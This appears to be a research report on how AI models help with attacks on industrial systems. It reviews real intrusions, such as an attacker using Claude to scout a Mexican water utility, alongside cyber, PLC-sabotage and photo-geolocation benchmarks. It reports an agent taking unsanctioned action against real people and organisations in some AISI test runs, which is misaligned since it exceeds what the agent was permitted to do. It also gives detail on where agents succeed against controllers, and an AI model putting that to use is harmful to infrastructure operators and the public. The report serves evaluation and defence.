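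This case is also awkward for evaluations that test the two halves of an attack separately, because the intrusion was the reconnaissance. A cyber test that ends when the model gains access would leave out interpreting the images, while an image test that supplies the pictures would leave out how the attacker got them. Neither would measure whether the model could help achieve what the GRU wanted, which was to find out where the supplies were.

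### The water utility in Monterrey

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is the most detailed public account of an AI model being used in an intrusion near industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Another company, Gambit Security, recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos helped analyse the part about the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey.

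Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. One was a 17,000-line program written entirely by Claude. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude identified a server that linked the office network to industrial systems and rated it a valuable target. Its attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

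The attacker asked Claude for a broad search of the network but did not ask it to look for industrial equipment, and showed no real knowledge of the subject. The server ran a commercial product whose maker publishes documentation, so recognising it was much easier than what Langner did when he worked out how a centrifuge cascade behaved from dots on a screen. Even so, Claude supplied expertise that the attacker apparently lacked.

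It is unclear how much uplift this amounts to. Dragos reports that Claude found the server within hours of the break-in, and that people doing the same work by hand usually take considerably longer. It also estimates that AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours. These are the judgements of experienced analysts, but there was no comparison group, and nobody knows what this attacker would have managed without AI. The help did not get the attacker into the OT, because the attacker could not get past the login. Models have improved a great deal since January 2026, so this failure offers little reassurance about later ones.

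Dragos sells OT security, including a monitoring product, so its advice that firewalls and patches are no longer enough without monitoring suits its business. But it also wrote that it had not seen autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in its investigations, and that the models offered no new OT-specific capabilities. Those findings don't help it sell its products, which makes the rest of its account somewhat easier to trust.

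No air gap separated the attacker from that server, because the office network could reach it. Dragos describes no physical scouting either. All the information Claude gathered about the utility came through the network.

### AI-written scripts against industrial controllers

By August 2026, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued with four other US agencies, had warned that unnamed actors were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. These controllers run industrial machinery, and the most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals and food.

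These actors apparently got further than the one in Monterrey. According to the agencies, they read data from controllers and wrote data to them. The agencies judged that the actors were probably studying particular facilities and refining their tools so that they could cause disruption later. The advisory lists possible harm, including injuries and broken equipment, but reports none.

The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They gave no figures, and the advisory was meant to make owners act quickly, not to measure AI's effect. It is therefore better evidence that attackers find AI useful than of how much it helps them.

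The actors looked for controllers reachable from the internet, so again there was no air gap. "Reconnaissance" in the advisory means searching networks and reading data from devices, with no mention of anyone visiting or photographing a plant. AI-assisted "reconnaissance" in such reports is not evidence about physical scouting.

An attacker who can write to a controller may still be far from knowing what the change will do. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main remaining obstacle. It relays a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are putting their OT problems to public AI models, and that the knowledge that builds up there will eventually help attackers. This is a forecast, and no attack cited in support of it has so far depended on such knowledge.

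In October and November 2026, intruders tampered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets in France and elsewhere in Europe, spoiling food and targeting cold storage for blood. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* attributes the damage to poorly protected equipment that was open to the internet, rather than to AI. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) reports that an attack on an Israeli food processing plant earlier that year made a refrigeration unit fail. Spoiling food takes far less understanding of a process than wearing out centrifuges unnoticed. Help with physical reconnaissance would probably add little against targets like these.

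In the most recent official warning, on 5 December 2026, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations. Neither statement distinguishes office computers from industrial ones, so they don't show how often AI-enabled attacks now reach OT.

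### Why the combined pattern looks rare

Sorting the main cases by their ingredients separates the AI-assisted ones from the rest.

| Case | Air gap | Physical scouting | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks in ESET's 2021 review | Yes | Unclear; a few needed a person on the ground | None reported |
| OPCW, 2018 | No | Yes | None reported |
| Cameras, from 2022 | No | Done through the cameras | None reported |
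| Monterrey, 2026 | No | None reported | Yes |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | No | None reported | Yes |

Attackers may have used AI on the easiest targets. Anybody can reach many controllers over the internet without travel, an insider or photographs. If so, AI has so far added attempts mainly where attackers did not need physical reconnaissance, and the record contains almost no information about how much it would help an attacker who needed both physical reconnaissance and cyber intrusion.

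Investigators would also struggle to detect the combination if it occurred. The Monterrey case is so well documented because Gambit recovered the attacker's own materials. An attacker who used a model to interpret pictures of a site would leave no trace of that on the victim's network. The groups with the strongest record against isolated networks also hide best. They have their own specialists, so they may gain less from a model than a newcomer would. Four cases and one review can't establish whether AI-assisted scouting is absent or just undetected.

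## How AI is tested on cyber intrusion and industrial equipment

Real attacks have no comparison group, and investigators usually see only part of what happened. Evaluators who build their own targets can record every step a model takes and see where it gets stuck. They also choose what the model starts with, and nearly all of them give it a connection to the target.

In most of these tests, the model works as an agent. It writes commands, a program runs them and returns the results, and this repeats until the model finishes or uses up its budget. Evaluators often set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. No person helps with the hacking, so the scores measure what the model can do by itself rather than uplift, which also depends on who is using the model.

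### Short hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks and similar self-contained problems, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system it is given.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, summarizes a model's results as a single number, the time horizon. This is the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is how long a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

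In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

By May, models were close to solving the whole suite. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate a time horizon. The institute keeps the limit so it can still compare models, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

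A suite in this state can still show that a model is good at short hacking tasks, but it can hardly measure further improvement. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the month before, reports a 73% success rate on tasks that AISI rated expert-level. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

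Digital Today, a Korean news site, relays later scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the hardest tier of tasks. The two reports' scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between the models, so the ranking means little. GPT-5.5's speed on one task is more informative. It worked out the inner logic of a program in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, a job that might take a human expert 12 hours.

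Similar contests exist for industrial equipment. Alias Robotics entered its own AI security tool in a 2025 contest run by Dragos and reports that the tool solved 32 of 34 challenges. This is a vendor's account of its own product, though another company set the problems. Some of the work involved analysing recorded network traffic, which takes knowledge of industrial systems but doesn't involve controlling them.

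### Simulated networks

A cyber range demands more persistence than a short task because the model has to carry out many interdependent steps. AISI has two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and, according to The Decoder, simulates an industrial control system.

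On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators count the steps it completes, and completing them all solves the range. There are no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off a security alert. AISI calls the networks undefended, although Digital Today's report describes the ranges as simulating defences as well as networks.

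The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10, making it the second model to complete one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

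Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A modest gain in reliability can also double the success rate on a long chain, which explains why scores on such ranges can jump from one version of a model to the next. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to solve the range 30% of the time, and 98.4% of the time to solve it 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them.

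The newer version was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, and AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment (OT).

The same problem affects any test whose steps must be completed in order. An early failure hides what the model could have done later, so an evaluator who reports only the final result may blame the wrong skill. The risk is greater for a blended attack, because a model that fails at reconnaissance produces no evidence about its ability to carry out the intrusion. Evaluators can avoid this by starting some runs at a later step.

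The institute deliberately makes its cyber tests permissive. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models may have open internet access and run with some safety filters disabled. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but an attacker using a commercial product would have to deal with the filters. The approach also proved risky in July 2026, when the institute ran one challenge 122 times and an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

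### Newer models and real software

The models in those range results are no longer the strongest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of a later model by the security company Irregular, in collaboration with the model's developer, OpenAI. One suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. The evaluators plant no flaws, so the model may have to find one that nobody knew about. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

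Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the predictions were not very accurate. Neither model solved any from the top difficulty tier. On a second suite, made up of long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, and at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios.

It improved much less at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on a set of short evasion tasks, up from 51% for its predecessor. This matters for attacks that depend on staying hidden, as Stuxnet did. Scores from tests without defenders don't reflect this weakness.

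OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither criterion tests whether the model understands a physical process.

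The rating appears to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can attack "well-protected systems" with the right tools and access, so the difference may come from the set-up. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

Developers' own tests concentrate on software too. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did better than another recent model on almost every cyber test. The four tests it names all involve software flaws, including some in the Firefox browser.

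Their successors came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone but has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and organisations can apply for Mythos if they have a beneficial use for it. An attacker's uplift therefore depends on which of the two they can use and how well the safeguards hold.

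### Files and devices from a substation

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, the parts of a power grid where computers control high-voltage switches and protective devices. In 30 tasks, the model had to extract facts from configuration files, such as how many devices of a certain kind a substation has. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. The remaining 21 used software that imitated a live device.

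The researchers scored answers to the first 60 tasks by matching text. For live tasks, a separate program checked the device's internal state, so a model could not pass just by claiming success. The strongest model, GPT-5.1, got 86.4% of all tasks right, and the weakest, GPT-5 nano, got 43.3%. A typical GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents.

Much depended on the tools. In some runs the models had only general-purpose commands, and in others they also had a toolkit that the researchers had written for substation equipment. Across comparable runs, the toolkit raised the success rate from 58.1% to 77.8%. The effect was largest on the live tasks:

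| Model | Live tasks, general commands | Live tasks, with the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Keppler and colleagues conclude that models understand the terminology of substations but struggle to manipulate live systems. Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because GPT-5.1 hardly struggled once it had suitable tools, and it was far from the strongest model by the end of 2026. But specialists wrote those tools, so the higher scores partly reflect their expertise. An attacker with neither the expertise nor the tools would get results closer to those in the middle column.

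The configuration files came from real hardware and describe a substation's layout and equipment. Stuxnet's makers needed this kind of information about Natanz, and may have needed an insider to get it. GPT-5.1 answered about 95% of the questions on such files correctly, with or without the toolkit. This is good evidence that a model can help someone understand a site's documents if they already have them, but CritBench doesn't test how they would get the documents.

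The emulated device also was not connected to any physical process. The scoring program could confirm that a switch had changed state, but the test did not determine what would happen to the grid as a result.

### Real controllers running simulated plants

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added the missing industrial process by connecting four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to simulated plants in a hardware-in-the-loop test. The plants were a tank with a fluctuating level, a heating process, a process that combined level and temperature, and a set of four linked tanks. The agent's goal was to push the plant into an unsafe condition and hold it there for 30 seconds.

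Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, the goal and live readings from the plant. It could run its own programs and use public software for communicating with controllers. It was not told which communication method the controller used, which of the controller's stored values affected the plant, or how the control program worked. It had up to 100 actions and an hour to finish. The rules limited how fast it could send requests and barred it from managing the controller itself.

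Five models each attempted every combination of controller and plant three times, for a total of 240 runs. Before counting any runs, the researchers confirmed that each plant stayed stable for an hour when left alone and that a script with full knowledge of the set-up could reach the goal. A failed run can therefore be attributed to the agent.

The researchers defined six milestones, which they call flags, because a single success rate would not show where the agents failed. After each run, they awarded flags by applying fixed rules to records of the network traffic, the controller and the simulated plant. The agents could not see the flags, and their own reports of progress did not count.

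| Flag | What the agent achieved | Runs | Share of runs at the previous flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Found the service through which the controller communicates | 191 | 80% of all 240 |
| Read | Obtained valid data from the controller | 142 | 74% |
| Write | Got the controller to accept a new value | 141 | 99% |
| Manipulate | Changed a value that the control process uses | 137 | 97% |
| Disrupt | Kept the plant in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
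| Impact | Held the full unsafe condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

Overall, 31% of the runs ended in impact. Most of the other runs failed at one of two points, which Zhou and colleagues describe as barriers. In 98 runs, the agent failed to establish communication with the controller. In another 62, it made a relevant change but failed to turn it into a lasting physical effect. Very few runs ended between these two points, because an agent that could read from these controllers could nearly always also write to them.

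Two of the four controllers caused almost all the failures at the first barrier. On one, all 60 runs found the service but only 12 obtained data. On the other, only 12 of 60 runs found the service, and all 12 obtained data. When the researchers replaced the physical controllers with a software controller that used a single common interface, all 60 runs changed a relevant value and 30 reached impact. The researchers warn plant owners not to rely on an unfamiliar interface for protection, because it slows an agent down without controlling who may connect.

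The difficulty of the second barrier depended on the plant. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four linked tanks. In the four-tank plant, the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a narrow range, and changing one tank affected the others.

Results also varied widely by model. GPT 5.5 reached impact in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Only GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and plant, although it succeeded all three times with only 9 of them. Refusals counted as failures, so some failures may not reflect a lack of skill.

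The second barrier stopped the other four models far more often than GPT 5.5, a difference hidden by pooling the results. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and reached impact in 38 of them, or 95%. The other four models together changed one in 97 runs and reached impact in 37, or 38%. The physics of these plants hardly hindered GPT 5.5, and 8 of its 10 failures occurred because it could not communicate with one of the two difficult controllers. Stronger models have come out since, so the overall rate of 31% is probably well below what the best agents could achieve by December 2026.

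### Trial and error in place of site knowledge

Zhou and colleagues compare their results with Stuxnet, whose makers needed to know a great deal about their target in advance. A capable agent can now learn some of this by interacting with the controller. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI system could partly replace reconnaissance, and testing only the cyber half of an attack would capture more of the combined uplift than it first appears to.

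The results support the argument fairly well for a plant that an attacker can reach over a network. The agents often worked out which of the controller's stored values mattered without having a map of them. But they did it by repeatedly changing a value and watching the plant respond, and they did better when they could see more of the process. No operator was there to notice the failed attempts or take over the controls.

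An attacker would often have to do without this trial and error at an isolated plant, because about half of the frameworks in ESET's review could not receive new instructions. An agent could experiment on a replica beforehand, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly did, but somebody would still need knowledge of the site to build it.

The goals were also much cruder than Stuxnet's. An overfull tank is easy to notice, while Langner thinks the damage at Natanz had to look like ordinary wear. The simulated plants were simplified, and the researchers did not measure damage to equipment or effects on a whole site. PLCBench is strong evidence that agents can work out how an unfamiliar controller operates and disturb a simple process, but much weaker evidence that they can secretly sabotage a complex one.

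### Company laboratories and attack planning

Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, has gone further by letting agents operate physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests in the company's isolated OT laboratory, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they adapted when blocked.

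In January 2026, the attacker in Monterrey failed to get from the utility's office network into its industrial systems. Nine months later, agents could make a similar crossing in a laboratory, but the laboratory was not a copy of the utility and its defences may have been easier to get through. Like a nearly full score on AISI's short tasks, a perfect score doesn't show how much harder the scenarios could have been before the models failed.

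The company also publishes a ranking of models by offensive skill. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) states that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack "against a real network" by itself. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) explains that in these tests each model controls a real computer and attacks a controlled network environment. The machines were therefore real, but the models did not attack an organisation during its normal operations.

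Booz Allen, which was expanding its line of cybersecurity products, has a commercial interest in these findings. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the company tested 18 American and Chinese models, and that its methods for countering AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%. Evidence that AI attackers are dangerous and that the company's own defences work well helps sales, so independent replication would be especially useful. The broad finding that agents can operate industrial equipment is easier to accept, because Zhou and colleagues found something similar on real controllers.

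Anthropic has a comparable interest in showing that its models help defenders. Its *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Researchers there used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than they would otherwise have needed. Because people worked with the model, the result is closer to uplift than the score of an agent working alone. But the time saved appears to be an estimate, and the researchers were specialists, so the result doesn't indicate how much a novice would gain.

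Other projects examine planning separately from carrying out an attack. Frenos sells a digital twin, a software copy of an industrial network on which its AI can look for possible routes of attack without risk to the plant. The company presented the product in a webcast hosted by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The approach can help owners decide which weaknesses to fix first. It is less suited to measuring what an outside attacker could do, because the AI works from a copy whose maker has already found out what is on the network and how it fits together.

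In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) had four leading models write plans for coordinated attacks on industrial networks. They assessed detection as well as planning by checking the plans against two network monitors, one of them a commercial product. They also recorded just over 24 hours of activity on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, including 436 attacks, to help others train detection systems. "Coordinated" here does not imply any scouting of a site.

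### What the evaluators supply

The tests differ in how much of an attacker's work the evaluators do in advance.

| Test | Network access | Target address and process description | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Supplied | Target supplied; no physical process | None |
| AISI, ranges | Supplied | The model explores the network itself | None; alerts carry no penalty |
| Keppler and colleagues, live tasks | Supplied | Address supplied; no physical process | None |
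| Zhou and colleagues | Supplied | Both supplied, with live readings | No operators; automatic protection stays on |
| Townsend, on Booz Allen's laboratory | The network's edge is already breached | The industrial systems are unfamiliar to the models | Something blocks the models at times |

Supplying network access is reasonable when a test measures what an agent can do after a break-in, but for an isolated plant it skips the step of crossing the air gap. Agents in PLCBench also started with a process description, so they knew that they were dealing with a tank or a heater and what would count as unsafe. An outsider might have to learn this from documents, staff or pictures of the plant.

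None of the tests by AISI, Keppler and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues is described as using photographs, video or site plans. The agents worked with text: written instructions, commands and their output, and readings from the plant. The substation layouts in CritBench were also structured text files. The tests therefore gave models no opportunity to recognise a controller in a photograph or read a control-room screen as Langner did.

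## How AI is tested on images, maps and sensor data

Tests of what AI models can learn from pictures are separate from tests of hacking. Some researchers run them to find out whether a model threatens people's privacy, and others because they want help with mapping or safety monitoring. In most of these tests, evaluators give a vision-language model an image and ask where it was taken or what it shows.

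### Measuring how far off a guess is

Geolocation means working out where a photograph comes from using only what is visible in it. Evaluators start with photographs whose coordinates they know, hide the location data and ask the model for a latitude and longitude. They then calculate the distance between the guess and the true location with the haversine formula, which allows for the curvature of the Earth:

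*d* = 2*r* · arcsin √[ sin²((*φ*₂ − *φ*₁) / 2) + cos *φ*₁ · cos *φ*₂ · sin²((*λ*₂ − *λ*₁) / 2) ]

Here *φ*₁ and *λ*₁ are the true latitude and longitude in radians, *φ*₂ and *λ*₂ are the guessed ones, and *r* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

Most studies summarise these distances as a median error, or as the share of guesses that fall within some radius of the true location, such as 1 km. Suppose a model makes five guesses that are 0.5, 20, 50, 400 and 9,000 km off. The median error is 50 km, and 20% of the guesses are within 1 km. The mean error is 1,894 km, because the 9,000 km error makes up most of the total.

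### Street scenes and social media photographs

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much general-purpose models threaten privacy by testing them on 1,602 Google Street View images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km and a mean error of 681 km. It named the right country for 85% of the images but the right city for only 14%. Three other commercial models also had median errors below 300 km. The human baseline was weak. It consisted of eight volunteers, including the researchers, who had little or no practice and a median error of 3,737 km.

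Jay and colleagues then tested some models with tools on 319 of the images. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could look around from the same camera position, its mean error fell 30.6% by the fifth guess. Someone who finds a single photograph online can't turn the camera, so this gain may not carry over to ordinary pictures.

Reverse image search raised GPT-4o's mean location error from 793 km to 1,470 km. Its country accuracy reportedly fell from 80% to under 4%, but its median error only rose from 197 km to 368 km. A model that almost never identifies the right country should have a larger median error, so part of the reported drop in accuracy may be a recording error.

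How accurately AI models can locate a picture depends heavily on the kind of picture. Worried about stalking and surveillance, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of pictures that resembled social media posts within 1 km of their true location. It placed only 11.6% of generic street scenes from around the world within 100 km, which was the best result of any model.

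About 85% of the social-media-like pictures contained text, so part of the 61% score probably comes from reading that text. Every model's score on this set is a whole number, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 of the 1,000 available pictures. If so, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

OpenAI's o3 gave no usable answer about a third of the time and o4-mini 61% of the time, yet o3 had the best average accuracy at naming cities. A capable model can therefore get a low score for accuracy within 1 km because it often declined to answer.

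*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images designed to test reasoning and web search as well as recognition, with uses such as search and rescue in mind. For 500 panoramas, the model chooses among four countries, usually neighbours. For the other 310 images, it has to find a much more precise location, usually a town, a street or exact coordinates. Written answers can earn partial credit for getting the larger areas right. The researchers removed easy panoramas, such as those with national flags.

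Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 56.3%, and the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) scored 34.7%. Web search improved street-level results by an average of 6.5%, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying countries by 13.2%. Models did up to 42.7% better on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from a Chinese video site. An average score may therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy in a particular country.

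None of these results measures uplift, but journalists have come closer. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025 that compared models with Google Lens, the standard tool for finding a photograph's location. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high clearly performed best, but Google Lens beat most of the other models. For many models at that time, the gain over a free existing tool may have been zero or negative.

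Investigators may also need to know when a photo was taken. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes an experiment in which models identified the location more often than the date. When a model got the location wrong, it often got the date wrong too.

### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a geolocation test on 6,000 Flickr photographs spread across the continents. The models had no search tools. Its chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, compares the models with players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from Street View.

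| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

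Champions are the top 0.01% of players. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photographs, but the players and the models were tested on different pictures. The human figures, which Haas and colleagues published in 2024, come from 458 duels on Street View scenes that players could move around in. The models got a single still photograph each time, though the photographs were more varied. Settling the matter would require testing expert players on the same 6,000 photographs.

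Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 places 1.7 times as many pictures within 1 km. The number placed within 1 km is more informative for finding a particular building, because a median error of 37 km corresponds to a circle of about 4,300 square kilometres.

Anthropic designed the tests around the work of an intelligence "targeter", who identifies people or things of interest and locates them. In another test, models estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of old posts. The best median error was 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one of six models reliably placed 8% of the users within 1 km. In a third test, models used invented social media content to identify which accounts belonged to the same person.

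The rest of the post describes tests in which models wrote control programs for simulated drones and improved them over several flights. Stronger models generally did better, but none could consistently handle the hardest settings.

Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. It uses the results to argue for its new safeguards and for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips, so it had some reason to emphasise the danger. Its definition of targeting includes facilities, but every intelligence test in the post is about people.

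### How leaked images inflate scores

A geolocation score can be too high if the model has already seen the test pictures or very similar ones. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a less obvious version of this problem. Specialised geolocation systems learn from a large collection of photographs or search it for similar ones. If the collection includes other pictures by the person who took the test picture, the system may match the camera and shooting habits instead of the place.

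In four of the five benchmarks checked, between 56% and 98% of test images came from photographers who also appeared in the collection. One collection contained 534 of the test images. The fifth benchmark had no overlap, but only 198 people took its 2,997 test pictures, so its results depend heavily on where those people travelled.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues made two copies of a street-view collection. They removed every image by the photographers who took the test images from one copy, and the same number of random images from the other. A leading specialised system named the right country for 47% of test images with the first copy and 73% with the second. Collection size cannot explain the difference, because both copies were the same size.

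As a result, two general-purpose models that did not use the collections rose to first and second place in the rankings. The better one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the right country for 66% of the street scenes and placed 24% of a separate set of Flickr photographs within 1 km. Privacy researchers who relied on the old rankings would have worried about the wrong systems.

General-purpose models may also have a leakage problem, because their training data from the web could include the test pictures. Anthropic drew its photographs from a well-known public collection, so it ran another test with pictures from after the models' training data ended and found a similar distribution of results. This is decent evidence that the models did not simply remember the photographs, though Anthropic gives no separate figures for that test.

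### Knowing where a place is and knowing what it does

Attackers usually know where a power station is. Langner learned about Natanz from press photographs by understanding the control-room screens they showed, not by working out where the plant was.

Geolocation tests don't measure that kind of understanding. A model could get a perfect score by reading a street sign outside a factory without being able to tell what the factory makes. A model might also recognise a type of pump in a photograph but be unable to identify the country it was in. Geolocation is more relevant to attacks that depend on where a particular person is, as some of the GRU's did.

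Tests on satellite images, fixed-camera footage and heat-sensor data come somewhat closer to testing whether AI can work out what happens at a site. But the best-documented ones cover visible objects, events or temperatures, not what a plant produces, how its machines depend on each other or what would happen if one failed.

### Satellite and aerial images

Remote-sensing benchmarks use satellite and aerial images, mainly to develop models for mapping and observing the Earth. A typical one, VRSBench, has questions about the category, number, position, colour and shape of objects, and about the general scene.

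*FUSE-RSVLM* (2025) reports that open general-purpose models typically do worse on remote-sensing benchmarks than on everyday images. It attributes this to their limited training on high-resolution images taken from directly overhead and their difficulty with fine distinctions in land use. The second weakness matters more here because land use is the closest these benchmarks come to testing whether a model can identify what a facility does. The paper also introduces its own specialised model, so its assessment of general ones may be biased.

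Researchers have since built tests for more kinds of overhead data. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) covers images from synthetic aperture radar, which can observe the ground at night and through cloud. It cites other 2026 benchmarks for satellite video and for reasoning about changes over long periods. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, lists another large radar benchmark, SARLANG-1M. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI publicly demonstrated its models on geospatial tasks soon after releasing o3. A demonstration doesn't measure how often a model fails, so it provides little evidence of reliability.

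*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about fixed cameras, but one of its tasks tests newer models on pictures taken by drones at an angle. The model reads a description of an object and draws a box around it. The score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area they cover, so 100 is a perfect match.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, scored highest on this task with 77, compared with 76 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three versions of Qwen3-VL, an older open-weight model, scored 16 to 21 points lower on this task than on a similar test with ordinary photographs. Finding a described object is therefore harder for these models in aerial images than in ordinary photographs, but still well within their abilities, and paying for a proprietary model brings no advantage.

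### Video from fixed cameras

Bhat and colleagues built the rest of VANTAGE-Bench for safety monitoring and for keeping records of operations. They tested 17 models to see whether those that do well on internet video can also follow footage from fixed cameras in warehouses, on roads and in other shared spaces. Such cameras record many people and vehicles at once, with long stretches in which nothing important happens.

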